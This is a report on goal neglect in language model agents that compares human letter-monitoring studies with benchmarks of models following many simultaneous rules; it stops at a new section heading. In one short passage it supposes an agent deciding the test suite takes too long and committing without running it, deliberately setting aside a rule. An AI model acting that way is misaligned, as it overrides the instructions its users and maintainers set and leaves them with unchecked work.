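# Goal neglect in language model agents under heavy instruction load

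## What goal neglect is and what an agent is asked to remember

Goal neglect is the failure to act on a requirement that one has understood and can still state. The term comes from the psychology of human attention, but what looks like a similar failure also appears in language model agents, programs that use a language model to work through a task over many steps. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) gave a model arithmetic word problems and an instruction, placed at the start of its input, to end each reply with a line stating the answer in a fixed form. When about 63,000 tokens (word pieces) of unrelated text separated the instruction from the problem, 51 of 200 replies lacked that line, although 47 of those 51 gave the correct number.

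Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996), in *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*, introduced the term for "disregard of a task requirement even though it has been understood and remembered". To the person concerned, they wrote, it is as though the requirement slips the mind. Nobody needs to suppose that a model has a mind for things to slip from in order to borrow the definition, because most of it describes behaviour that an experimenter can check. For a model it comes down to four tests:

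- The rule is still in the context, meaning the text that the model reads before it produces its next output.
- The model can keep the rule when the rule stands alone.
- The model can state the rule when someone asks for it.
- The model breaks the rule once other demands join it, such as more rules, a harder task or a longer session.

The missing answer line meets most of these criteria. The instruction was still in the context, and the model never omitted the line when the context was short, but omissions became common as unrelated text accumulated. Anchan and Sen did not ask the model what its instructions were, so it is unknown whether it could have stated the rule.

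That question is also weaker evidence for a model than for a person. Duncan, Schramm and colleagues (2012), in *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*, questioned people after a task, when the instructions were no longer in front of them. In 65% of the cases of neglect, the person still gave the rule correctly. A model asked the same question can usually find the rule in its context and copy it out. A correct answer therefore shows that the model can locate the rule when asked about it, but not that it remembered the rule when it had to act.

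### Where an agent's rules come from

Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". The model reads its context and writes some text. If the text contains a tool call, such as a command to run a project's tests, the surrounding program runs the command and appends the result to the context. The model then reads the whole context again and writes its next step. An instruction from the start of the session can guide a later step only if it is still in the context or in a file that the agent reads back in.

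The user writes only a small part of what an agent is asked to remember. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026), a test of coding agents, distinguishes six sources of an agent's instructions. The platform inserts defaults that users usually cannot edit. The developer writes a system prompt, which sets the agent's role and general conduct (the paper's example is "never expose secrets"). Each tool comes with a description of how to use it, and so does each skill, a reusable procedure for some kind of job. The software project's maintainers set out their conventions in files with names like CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. The sixth source is the user's request. Different people write these texts, often without knowing what the others have written.

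In this report, a rule is one requirement on how the agent does or presents its work, narrow enough that the record of a run shows whether the agent kept it. Huang and colleagues also allow a verdict of "not applicable". An agent that makes no commits in a session can't break a rule about commit messages, so counting that rule as kept would overstate how well the agent follows rules.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) examined the full requests that coding agents send to their models, using a 21-character test prompt. The latest requests ranged from 29,387 characters in OpenCode to 124,873 in Qwen Code. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the system prompt made up 13% of the request and the tool definitions 77.4%. Tool definitions contain instructions on behaviour as well as technical detail, so someone who reads only the system prompt will miss many of the instructions the agent must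 follow.

Project files add more instructions. Claude Code, for example, loads CLAUDE.md into the context at the start. According to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), the median project's instructions have 818 words, and a tenth of projects exceed 3,010. Almost all contain rules. Some are requirements, such as including a test plan in a pull request (a proposed change to the code), and others are prohibitions, such as not weakening a test to make it pass. In 79.3% of the projects, the rules cover the agent's own behaviour as well as the code. Instructions outside open-source software appear similar. *AGENTIF* (2025), which drew partly on industrial applications, counted an average of 14 constraints in 1,700 tokens of instructions.

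An agent fixing one small bug may have to follow dozens of rules. The number and complexity of those rules make up the instruction load, while the difficulty of the bug is the task load. An experiment that raises both at once cannot separate their effects on performance.

### Other reasons why an agent breaks a rule

Testing each rule alone helps separate failures caused by instruction load from failures on rules a model can't follow anyway. For *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) built a test with up to ten rules per prompt. They first removed rules that models seldom followed even singly, such as starting a particular paragraph with a particular word, because failures on those rules would have looked as if they were caused by the load.

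An agent can also lose an instruction entirely. When a session nears the limit of what the model can read, many agents use compaction, in which a model summarises the conversation so far and the agent continues from the summary. Claude Code's version keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs and discards redundant tool output. Anthropic warns that overly aggressive compaction can lose details whose importance shows only later. Suppose a user says "don't touch the database" in the first minute and the summary leaves it out. If the agent alters the database an hour later, that isn't goal neglect, because the instruction was no longer in its context.

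Rules may contradict one another. Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, collected 3,387 instruction files from 1,000 software projects, many of which keep separate files for separate agents. They compared 386 pairs of corresponding sections by hand and found that 16.1% gave divergent guidance. In Dawarich, an application for recording one's location history, AGENTS.md requires agents to check JavaScript formatting with Prettier, while CLAUDE.md requires Biome. Some divergence may be intentional, since the files are meant for different agents. But an agent that reads both and runs only Biome breaks a rule without having neglected it. Laboratory tests can avoid this problem. Harada and colleagues identified which of their rules conflicted, such as all capitals and all lower case, and never put such a pair in one prompt.

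Conflict with habit is harder to rule out. Some rules oppose what a model does by default. *Rule reactivation and capture errors in goal directed behaviour* gives a human example, in which someone sits down at the computer to pay the bills, sees the browser icon and starts answering email. Psychologists call this a capture error, in which a more practised action displaces the intended one. An agent may follow a rule against its default when that is the only rule but break it under load, and all four tests would then give the same results as for neglect. Both causes may also be present, with load weakening the rule and habit determining what the model does instead. Researchers can check for a conflict by running the task without the rule to see what the model does by default, as Huang and colleagues did for many of theirs. This check also identifies cases where an agent gets credit for following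 a rule but would have done the same thing without it.

An agent can also disregard a rule deliberately. For example, an agent told to run the complete test suite before each commit might write in its reasoning that the suite takes too long, then commit without running it. As in goal neglect, the rule is in the context, the model can state it and can follow it in easier circumstances, and it fails to do so when the work becomes heavier. The difference is that the model considered the rule and set it aside. The written reasoning can reveal this when it mentions the rule, but leaving the rule out is only weak evidence of neglect, since a model may not write down everything that affects its output.

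The four tests are therefore good at ruling out inability and lost instructions, but much less good at ruling out habit and choice. Another possible explanation is arithmetical and requires only that the agent make mistakes in handling its rules at an ordinary rate.

### Many rules and small errors

Two common scores for an agent with several rules are per-rule compliance, the share of rules it follows, and full compliance, the share of its outputs that follow every rule. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, reported both for IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with rules that a short program can check, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas. GPT-4, then a leading model, followed 83.6% of the rules but followed every rule in only 76.9% of its replies. The gap is modest because each prompt had only a few rules.

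The gap between how often an agent keeps any one rule and how often it keeps all of them widens quickly as rules are added. Suppose the agent keeps each of n rules with the same probability p, and that failures are independent. The probability of keeping them all is then pⁿ. An agent that keeps each of 20 rules 95% of the time keeps all 20 about 36% of the time, because 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

| Per-rule compliance (p) | All of 5 rules | All of 10 | All of 20 | All of 50 |
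|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |

In every row p stays the same, so the agent is as likely to follow any given rule when it has fifty as when it has one, yet full compliance still falls sharply as rules are added. To follow all 20 rules in 90% of its outputs, it would have to follow each one about 99.5% of the time. A fall in full compliance alone is therefore not evidence that a heavier load makes the agent less likely to follow each rule.

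Real failures need not be independent or evenly spread. An agent that always follows 19 of its 20 rules and never follows the other has 95% per-rule compliance and zero full compliance. An agent that breaks all 20 rules in one output out of 20 and is otherwise perfect scores 95% on both measures. An average over rules cannot distinguish these agents from one that makes scattered slips, which is a reason to examine each rule separately where the data allow it. Of the three, the agent that never follows one particular rule most resembles a person showing goal neglect.

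A load effect differs from the arithmetic in that p itself falls as demands are added. Harada and colleagues predicted full compliance by multiplying the success rates of the individual rules. When they took those rates from prompts with a single rule, the prediction for ten rules missed the observed figure by 0.34 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they took the rates from prompts with ten rules, it missed by 0.02. Most of the error in the first prediction therefore came from the fall in p under load.

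Even p can fall for reasons other than the number of rules. In the same authors' coding test, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, obeyed a line-length limit 99% of the time when that was the only rule, and 20% of the time when there were five others. One of the five required the code to include the MIT licence notice, a block of legal prose that also has to fit within the limit. The two rules are compatible, but the licence rule may well have made the line-length limit harder to obey.

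*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) measures the effect of task load as compliance with a rule in its original short prompt minus compliance when the same prompt has a further task attached. The three models in the study already broke between 11% and 14% of the rules in the short prompts, and the subtraction keeps those failures out of the load effect. The baseline still includes a light load, because a typical short prompt asks for an essay as well as capital letters, so the difference measures what the extra task adds to that load.

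## The letter-monitoring experiments on people

Psychologists have been trying to separate these causes in people since the 1990s, and much of their work uses a task called letter monitoring. Duncan and colleagues developed it for patients with frontal lobe damage, then found that some healthy adults fail it in the same way.

### What happens in a trial

Arabacı, Cakir and Parris (2024), in *The effect of high-frequency rTMS over left DLPFC and fluid abilities*, give exact timings for their version of the task, which follows the original instructions. Each trial lasts about eight seconds.

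1. The words WATCH LEFT or WATCH RIGHT appear for one second, and the screen then stays blank for another second.
2. Ten pairs of characters follow, one character on each side of a central dot. A pair consists of two letters or two digits. It stays on the screen for 200 milliseconds, with a blank of the same length before the next pair. The person reads aloud the letters on the instructed side and ignores the digits.
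3. A plus or minus sign appears in the centre for 200 milliseconds. Plus means "watch right" and minus means "watch left", whichever side the person has been watching so far.
4. Three more pairs follow. The first is always digits and the other two are letters, which the person should read from the side that the sign indicates.

On half the trials the sign is an instruction to switch sides, and on the other half it is an instruction to stay on the same side. A person who ignores the sign and keeps watching the same side will be right on every trial without a switch, so a score of 50% can mean that they disregarded the rule completely.

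Several checks make it hard to attribute failures to confusion about the task. Arabacı and colleagues counted a trial only if the person had read at least three letters from the correct side in the first five pairs. Participants practised until they could say what the signs meant, and repeated the rule between blocks of trials. The experimenters also put paper labels marked PLUS and MINUS on the matching sides of the monitor. These labels are about as close as a human experiment comes to keeping the rule in context throughout, as it is for a model.

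In 1996 Duncan and colleagues reported that patients with frontal lobe damage often did not respond to the sign at all. They kept reading from the side they had started on, although they could state what the sign meant before and after the task. Some older adults did the same, mostly those who scored low on fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Psychologists usually measure this ability with puzzles about shapes, such as Cattell's Culture Fair test. The researchers concluded that general intelligence, the common factor behind scores on very different mental tests, largely reflects the control functions of the frontal lobes. The paper did not describe where in the frontal lobes the patients' damage lay, so the anatomical part of this claim was coarse.

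People have far less trouble with the first half of the trial. *Attention, intelligence and the frontal lobes* (Duncan, 1995) had already linked neglect to new tasks and to surroundings that only weakly prompt the right action. The plus sign is a weak prompt because it appears for only a fifth of a second. By then the person has spent four seconds reading from one side, so even this classic demonstration of goal neglect involves a small habit of reading from that side.

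### Extra rules that never applied

Duncan, Parr and colleagues (2008), in *Goal neglect and Spearman's g*, asked whether neglect depends on how much people have to do or on how many rules they have learned. In one experiment, participants did letter monitoring and, in separate blocks, a version in which they added up numbers. Some heard the rules for both at the start, while others heard each set just before the block that needed it. Those who heard all the rules at the start ignored the second side cue more often, and the difference was greatest among people with low fluid intelligence. Iveson, Della Sala and colleagues (2017), in *Goal neglect, fluid intelligence and processing speed*, put the size of this interaction between instructions and fluid intelligence at d = 0.8, which is large by the usual conventions.

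Another of the 2008 experiments is cleaner, because participants never used the extra rules. *Goal neglect and knowledge chunking in the construction of novel behaviour* (Bhandari and Duncan, 2014) describes it in detail. Each trial showed two digits, each inside a coloured shape. If the shapes matched in colour or in form but not both, the person pressed a key on the side of the larger digit. Otherwise, the person did nothing. One group learned only these rules. The other group also learned and practised adding the digits when they had no shapes around them. The experimenters then told this group that no such trials would appear, and none did.

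Both groups then did exactly the same task. Yet people who had learned the extra rule were much more likely to break one of the others throughout the task, typically by pressing the key when the shapes matched in both respects. Forgetting did not explain the errors, because many of these people recalled the broken rule correctly afterwards. So neglect grew with the complexity of the whole set of instructions, including a part that the participants knew to be irrelevant. By contrast, when people do two things badly because they are doing both at once, the problem usually ends as soon as they stop doing one of them.

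A later brain-scanning study produced a milder form of the effect in people whose recall was perfect. Tschentscher, Mitchell and Duncan (2017), in *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network*, had 36 people memorise either two or four rules, each linking a geometric figure to a picture. A figure at the start of each 29-second stretch told them which picture to respond to, so only one rule applied at a time. People in the lower-scoring half missed more of their targets when they had memorised four rules. The frontal and parietal brain regions that many demanding tasks engage also responded less to the important pictures in this group. But the rates of misses and false alarms were only 1% to 4%, so these were occasional lapses, whereas Duncan's patients disregarded a rule entirely.

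### The task model

To explain the harm done by idle rules, Duncan and colleagues proposed in 2008 that people turn instructions into a *task model*, a mental control structure that holds the rules and facts of the task. Its capacity is limited, so rules compete for a place in it as instructions come in. A weakly represented rule may fail to control behaviour even though the person can still recite it.

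The task model would have to differ from ordinary short-term memory, which holds a phone number for a few seconds. It must hold a whole set of rules explained over several minutes, and the 2008 results imply that it keeps even the rules the participant knows will not be needed.

Duncan and colleagues tested in 2012 whether this memory for rules differs from the kinds that psychologists usually measure. They taught 88 people, aged 19 to 65, five rules for responding to displays of animals and five for displays of shapes. Nobody began until they could give the right response for every rule. Each display then lasted two seconds, and on average people responded correctly to only 56% of them. The researchers counted a rule as neglected when a person got fewer than a quarter of its trials right, which happened in 28% of cases. People neglected the second rule in 42% of cases but the fifth in only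 19%.

Success at following the rules correlated with fluid intelligence at 0.57. Four standard memory tests, such as repeating a list of digits, correlated with it at between 0.35 and 0.45, though the difference between 0.57 and the highest of these, for a test of memory for positions, was not statistically significant. The correlation remained at 0.57 when the researchers left out every rule that a person had misremembered at the end, so the link between fluid intelligence and rule-following isn't simply due to some people forgetting the rules.

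Arabacı and colleagues tried to change neglect directly by applying 20 minutes of magnetic stimulation to a region of the left frontal lobe that supports working memory, the short-term holding and handling of information. Each of the 26 young adults also had a sham session, in which only the coil's edge touched the scalp. After real stimulation, participants neglected the sign less and did better on a standard working-memory test, once the analysis accounted for age and fluid ability. This supports a link between neglect and working memory. It is little evidence for a remedy, because the gains were larger in people with higher fluid ability, who are the least prone to neglect in most of these studies.

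### Which rules interfere with each other

Bhandari and Duncan found that additional rules differ in how much damage they do. If the task model simply filled up, any additional rule should do about as much damage as any other. Their participants did two sub-tasks that alternated at random. In the vehicle sub-task, a person saw a motorbike with two letters below it and touched the lower-case letter. On a quarter of the trials, a dot appeared beneath that letter, and the person had to touch the dot instead. The book sub-task was much the same but used different pictures and symbols.

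Either sub-task could have two extra rules for finding the right picture. For vehicles, a sign at the centre showed which side of the screen to look at, and the person had to choose the motorbike rather than the car on that side. These rules did not affect what to do about the dot. The researchers could therefore keep the total number of rules constant and vary only whether the two extra rules belonged to the same sub-task as the dot rule or to the other sub-task.

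The researchers pooled two experiments with 80 people in total. On trials that called for the exceptional response, such as touching the dot, accuracy was 92.4% when the extra rules belonged to the other sub-task and 82.8% when they belonged to the same one. Accuracy of 50% or less, which the researchers counted as a major failure, occurred in 3% and 12% of cases, respectively. Extra rules in the other sub-task had no detectable effect on these trials but had a small effect on the routine ones.

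As in 2008, learning the extra rules mattered more than applying them. In some blocks, half the trials of a complex sub-task showed a single picture, so participants had nothing to find. In the first experiment, accuracy on the exceptional response was 84.0% on these simple trials and 81.4% on the full ones. The difference was not significant.

The second experiment tested whether people keep the two sub-tasks apart because the experimenter explains them one after the other. For 24 people, the experimenter explained one sub-task completely and then the other. Another 24 heard the rules interleaved, with the first step of both sub-tasks, then the second step of both, and so on. The order made no significant difference, and many of those who heard the interleaved version regrouped the rules by sub-task on their own when they repeated them back. The important factor seems to be which rules belong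 to the same piece of work. Groups of 24 could miss a small effect of order, but the experiment doesn't support the idea that rearranging a set of instructions will reduce neglect.

Bhandari and Duncan explain this with what they call attentional episodes. At each step a person has to pick out the few rules that apply to the current decision and ignore the rest, which is harder when the irrelevant rules are closely tied to the relevant ones. The timing of the errors fits this account. Among people who went on to fail badly, the chance of a correct response started near 40% and fell almost to zero over roughly ten trials, while one particular wrong response became dominant. These people seem to have worked out a faulty procedure in those first trials and then kept using it.

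Some of these failures were not goal neglect in the strict sense. The second experiment had 48 major failures on the exceptional trials, and in 23 of them the person was following a misremembered rule, since the error matched the rule as they described it afterwards. The researchers removed these cases before comparing accuracy. Only 6 of the 48 failures involved simply ignoring the special symbol. More often, people confused the two symbols or made a response that belonged to another sub-task.

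### Splitting the problem for people

If picking out the relevant part is the difficult step, people should do better when someone does it for them. Duncan, Chylinski and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Complexity and compositionality in fluid intelligence* with matrix problems, in which a person works out the missing figure in a grid. They simplified the problems so that each required little memory and no speed, and was trivial once divided into its parts. People with low fluid intelligence still did badly, but their performance "radically improved" when the layout separated the parts for them.

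O'Brien, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive segmentation and fluid reasoning in childhood*, repeated the comparison with 115 children aged six to ten. In one version, the children saw an ordinary two-by-two grid and drew the missing item. In the other, the component features appeared in three separate cells. The children did better with the separated version, but those with low fluid intelligence did not benefit more than the others.

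These experiments support the idea of attentional episodes, but they don't show that splitting a task prevents goal neglect, because the puzzles contained no instruction that a person might understand and then ignore. The experimenters also knew the solution and divided the puzzles to fit it, whereas an agent that hands work to subagents has to work out a sensible division itself.

### Objections to the capacity account

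The most direct challenge comes from Iveson and colleagues, who tested 151 younger and 92 older adults on letter monitoring with either three rules or more than three, adding rules such as "ignore lower-case letters". The number of rules did not predict neglect in either age group. In older adults, slow reaction times did predict it, and fluid intelligence added nothing once the researchers accounted for speed. In a further experiment, they shortened the blank between pairs from 200 to 160 milliseconds, and older adults neglected the sign more often. The researchers think some people can't start applying the new rule before the next letters appear.

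These findings conflict less than they seem to. The older adults in the high-load condition had just one more rule than those in the low-load condition, which is a weak test of a capacity limit. The younger adults had a mean IQ of 120, and neglect is rare at that level. Iveson and colleagues suggest that the neglect reported in 2008 came from holding two similar sets of rules at once rather than from the number of rules. Speed can't fully explain neglect either, since Bhandari and Duncan gave people up to 20 seconds for each response and still found it. But the challenge weakens any simple claim that every additional rule displaces another.

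Another objection is that goal neglect may be several different failures. Biondo (2018), in *Characterising goal neglect by investigating the effects of complexity and task structure*, compared the task model with a "monitoring" account, in which people stop watching for the moment when a rule applies. Errors early in a task looked more like failures of the task model, and later errors more like failures of monitoring. Long practice combined with rare critical events produced more errors overall, and more of them came late. Biondo also found mixed evidence that complexity during the task itself sometimes affected neglect, contrary to the 2008 result. *When knowledge is not enough* reports that in preschool children, neglect of the first cue was associated with poor impulse control, while neglect of a later cue was associated with difficulty switching from one sorting rule to another.

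Habit, the cause of capture errors, is another possible explanation. According to one proposal in *The role of prefrontal cortex in cognitive control and executive function*, a review, people differ in how actively they maintain a goal, and they fall back on habit when they maintain it weakly. In the classic Stroop task, for example, people name the ink colour of a printed colour word. If word and ink agree on most trials, people drift into reading the word, and then make mistakes when the two differ. This explanation doesn't require a large number of rules. It may also account for the letter task, where the automatic response is to carry on with the same side.

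### What a fair comparison with models would measure

The idle rule is the most useful thing to borrow from the human work. An experimenter could give an agent additional rules for a kind of work that will not come up, tell it so, and see whether it breaks the remaining rules more often. The additional rules also lengthen the context, so the comparison prompt would need neutral text of the same length. The critical rule should also stay in the same position, which Iveson and colleagues ensured by placing every additional instruction before the rule about the sign. A further test, following Bhandari and Duncan, would keep the total number of rules fixed and move some of them between the agent's current job and an unrelated one.

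The letter task can detect neglect only on trials where following the sign and ignoring it lead to different letters. Similarly, a test of an agent can detect neglect only where the agent's default behaviour, as seen in a run without the rule, would break the rule. Scoring should also record what the agent did instead of following the rule, because carrying on as before, confusing two rules and applying a rule from another job suggest different causes. The test also needs evidence that the agent was otherwise doing the task, as the letters read before the sign provide in the letter task.

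People who neglect a rule also tend to break it nearly every time. To test for this in a model, researchers would need to run many sessions with the same rules and give each rule several chances to apply in each session. The order of the errors would then show whether the agent settles into a wrong procedure early, as Bhandari and Duncan's participants did, or starts well and lapses later.

The correlation with fluid intelligence will be harder to reproduce in language models. The 2012 study tested 88 people with a wide range of scores. Researchers could compare weaker and stronger models, but models from one developer share much of their training, so they are not independent in the way people are. A stronger model might also follow more rules only because its developer trained it more heavily to follow instructions.

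The time pressure in letter monitoring has no clear counterpart for a language model. People have 200 milliseconds to catch a sign before it disappears, whereas the sign stays in a model's context. The self-paced tasks of Bhandari and Duncan are therefore a better human comparison for an agent than letter monitoring.

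## From ten to 500 rules in one prompt

The simplest way to raise a model's instruction load is to keep the task the same and add rules to the prompt. Several experiments have done this in a single exchange, with no long session between the rules and the reply. They did not have the models state the rules afterwards, so they cannot establish goal neglect on their own. They can show whether per-rule compliance falls as the list grows, but a fall is harder to explain because a longer list often also makes the task harder.

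### Up to ten rules on a piece of writing

ManyIFEval, the ten-rule test by Harada and colleagues, uses 216 writing tasks from IFEval, such as a blog post about getting a good night's sleep. Each task appears in ten versions, with one to ten rules. The rules set, for example, the number of bullet points, a minimum length or a list of forbidden words, and a short program checks each one. The tasks stay the same as rules are added, which separates the effect of more rules from the effect of a different task. In IFEval, prompts with more rules also ask for different pieces of writing, so either could lower the score.

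GPT-4o, one of ten models from 2024 and early 2025 in the study, followed a single rule 94% of the time. With ten rules, its per-rule compliance was 85% and its full compliance was 21%. If it had followed each of the ten rules 94% of the time, it would have followed all ten in about 54% of its replies (0.94¹⁰). At 85% per rule, the figure is about 20% (0.85¹⁰), close to the 21% that the program counted. Full compliance fell by 73 percentage points, from 94% to 21%. Compounding explains about 40 of those points, and the model's lower reliability on each rule explains the other 33.

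The balance between the two varies widely across models. The table applies the same calculation to six of the models Harada and colleagues tested. The calculated values are approximate because they are based on rounded rates.

| Model | Per-rule, 1 rule | Per-rule, 10 rules | All ten, calculated from the 1-rule rate | All ten, calculated from the 10-rule rate | All ten, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
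| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke at least one rule in more than half of its replies to ten-rule prompts, mostly because it had more rules to break. Its per-rule compliance was only two points lower than with a single rule. Qwen2.5-72B had the same score with one rule, so a single-rule test would have rated the two models equal, but its per-rule compliance fell by 20 points with ten rules.

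A change in the mix of rules can also lower average compliance, but it is not the main cause here. Some of the 15 types are hard even alone. GPT-4o followed a rule about counting characters 62% of the time and a rule about the number of sentences 73% of the time, but it always added a title or avoided commas when that was the only rule. If the longer prompts contained more of the hard types, per-rule compliance would drop even if load had no effect. However, the researchers' forecast from single-rule rates accounted for the particular rules in each prompt and was still far off.

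Models that write out their reasoning before they reply did better on this test. DeepSeek-R1 kept all ten rules in 38% of its replies, twice the share of DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason first. In one published example, DeepSeek-R1 first restates all five rules in its prompt, then lists words containing the letter m because one rule requires at least six of them. Restating the rules puts them back into the context just before the reply, which might explain some of the gain. The extra planning might also contribute, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

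### Six coding rules

The same researchers' other test, StyleMBPP, takes 500 short Python problems and adds between one and six rules of style:

- The file includes the MIT licence notice.
- Indentation is two spaces, with no tabs.
- Every function has a description of its purpose.
- Comparisons with True, False and None take a recommended form.
- No line is longer than 79 characters.
- Variable names have at least three characters.

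On this test GPT-4o showed no load effect. Its per-rule compliance was 93% with one rule and 94% with six, while its full compliance fell from 93% to 68%. When given each rule alone, it followed four of them at least 99% of the time, the line limit 86.8% of the time and the rule on variable names 79.4% of the time. Multiplying those six rates also gives 68%, so the whole fall can be explained by the larger number of rules it had to follow at once, without any drop in per-rule compliance.

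Claude 3.5 Sonnet did far worse with all six rules. Its per-rule compliance was still 80%, which would give full compliance of about 26% if its failures were evenly spread, but only 1% of its answers followed every rule. Almost all of the decline came from the line limit, which it followed 97% of the time when that was the only rule and 2% of the time alongside the other five. Because every six-rule prompt contains the same six rules, these figures imply that it followed the other five about 96% of the time on average, which is no worse than its average for a lone rule. Gemini 1.5 Pro's drop on the line limit was similar but smaller.

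Of all the study's results, this one looks most like human goal neglect. The model could follow the line limit and had it in context, but broke it nearly every time. However, the licence notice may again be the cause. A model that reproduces a well-known legal text may also reproduce the long lines in which it has usually seen that text, which would make the failure a capture error. The two rules can be followed together, since GPT-4o followed all six rules in most of its answers. Testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only the licence rule and the line limit would help to identify the cause. If it still broke the line limit, the number of rules would not be the cause.

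Adding style rules hardly changed the share of answers that passed the problem's own tests. Reasoning helped less than in the writing test. Even at its highest reasoning effort, o3-mini followed all six rules only 37% of the time. A good score on IFEval, a general test of instruction following, did not predict success. DeepSeek-V3 scored slightly higher than GPT-4o on that test but followed all six style rules only 1% of the time.

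### Forecasting the fall

A developer can't test every combination of rules, so Harada and colleagues looked for a formula that would predict full compliance. They used logistic regression, which assumes that each added rule changes the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by a fixed amount. The formula uses only the number of rules, not their content. Even so, its predictions for new combinations of rules were typically within 0.1 of the observed value, and about 500 test prompts were enough to fit it for the writing tasks.

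The formula was less accurate when extrapolated to longer lists. When fitted on prompts with up to nine rules, its forecast for ten was off by 0.03 on average. The error rose to 0.09 when the data stopped at seven rules, and to 0.15 when it stopped at five. In the coding test, a formula fitted on up to three rules missed the six-rule results by 0.14 on average, with wide differences between models. Because the formula uses only the number of rules, it cannot predict that a licence notice will clash with a line limit, or which rule the model will break. It may still help someone decide whether to add a twelfth rule.

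### A judge model that misses broken rules

All these scores depend on a program doing the marking. Harada and colleagues also had GPT-4o mark a set of ManyIFEval replies. For prompts with five rules, full compliance was 0.815 by GPT-4o's marking and 0.574 by the program's. For prompts with ten rules, it was 0.657 by GPT-4o's marking and 0.213 by the program's.

The judge model's error grows with the number of rules, which distorts the effect the experiment is meant to measure. Going from five rules to ten lowered full compliance by 0.36 according to the program but by only 0.16 according to the judge model, so the judge model missed more than half of the drop. A judge model has to catch every broken rule in a reply to mark it correctly, so its task also gets harder as the list gets longer.

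Programs also make mistakes. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), a critical review of load tests that proposes a new one, points out that IFEval's checks can reject a required phrase because the model has put it in bold. Programs are no use for rules that call for judgement, such as whether a reply has the right style. The experts who marked answers for FollowBench, a benchmark with many such rules, agreed with one another in only 85% of cases. But there is little reason to rely on a judge model for rules about counts and formats. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva) also uses only fixed programs to score a benchmark that varies the number of simultaneous rules.

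### Up to 500 required words

An agent may have to follow dozens of rules, not just ten. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tests up to 500 by using a single kind of rule that is easy to multiply. In its test, IFScale, a model must write a professional business report, with a separate instruction for each exact word to include. The researchers drew the words from American companies' annual filings, removed near-synonyms and kept the 500 that were hardest for a small model to predict. Twenty models wrote reports for lists of 10 to 500 required words, in steps of ten, with five attempts at each list length. A program then searched the reports for the words.

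The best result at 500 words was 68.9%, from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Performance declined in three patterns as the number of words rose. Some models stayed almost perfect up to a threshold and then fell, some declined steadily, and others dropped steeply at first and then levelled off near the bottom. The table gives one or two examples of each pattern, with the approximate number of words included in brackets.

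| Model | Shape of decline | 50 words | 100 words | 250 words | 500 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, high reasoning effort | threshold | 99.6% (50) | 98.2% (98) | 97.8% (245) | 62.8% (314) |
| GPT-4.1 | steady | 98.8% (49) | 95.4% (95) | 74.0% (185) | 48.9% (245) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | steep, then level | 78.0% (39) | 43.4% (43) | 16.6% (42) | 8.5% (43) |
| Llama 4 Scout | steep, then level | 54.4% (27) | 27.2% (27) | 9.3% (23) | 6.7% (34) |

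Even models that score near the top can produce many incomplete reports. If o3's misses were independent, its 98.2% rate per word would mean that only about one report in six included all 100 words.

The numbers in brackets show that Claude 3.5 Haiku included about 40 of the required words whether the list had 50 or 500. It also took roughly as long to write its report in each case, between 9 and 12 seconds, which suggests that the reports did not get much longer. The model may have written a report of its usual length and included as many of the words as fitted comfortably. If so, its habit of writing short reports caused much of the steep decline in its score. Some of the words might have appeared without any instruction, but how many is unknown because Jaroslawicz and colleagues give no count for reports written without a list.

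Length was also a problem for stronger models. Given a list of 500 words, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word of the report had to come from the list. A judge model rated the reports' coherence. Most models kept their ratings up as the lists grew, but o3 and o4-mini dropped below the level set for a plausible business report. With 250-word lists, o4-mini took 436 seconds on average and included 86.8% of the words. With 500-word lists, it took 29 seconds and included 34.4%, which is fewer words in absolute terms. That looks more like giving up early than losing track of individual rules.

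At high loads, most errors were omissions, in which nothing resembling the required word appeared. The rest were modifications, such as "accountable" where the rule called for "accountability". With 500 required words, Llama 4 Scout made almost 35 omissions for every modification, and o3 made about six. A modification suggests that the rule still had some influence on the text. Neglect would produce omissions, but so would a report too short to hold all the required words.

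Averages over five attempts hide another kind of failure, which is inconsistency between attempts. Llama 4 Maverick included an average of 27.7% of the 500 required words, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points between attempts. One nearly perfect report and four that contained around a tenth of the words would give those figures. A fixed limit on how many words the model can handle would not explain the nearly perfect report.

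The order of the list mattered most at intermediate lengths. Jaroslawicz and colleagues divided the error rate in the last third of the list by the error rate in the first third. The ratio was low for short lists and, for most models, peaked at around 150 to 200 words, where models were more likely to miss later words. At 100 words, GPT-4.1 mini already missed words in the last third more than three times as often as words in the first third. Beyond 300 words, the ratio fell back towards 1.0 to 1.5 as models missed words throughout the list. Putting the important rules first may therefore help with a list of moderate length, but this advice doesn't apply to every model. In an earlier experiment by Li and colleagues, which Kutomanov reviews, GPT-4 favoured words near the start of a list and Llama 3 8B favoured words near the end.

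### The word test on newer models

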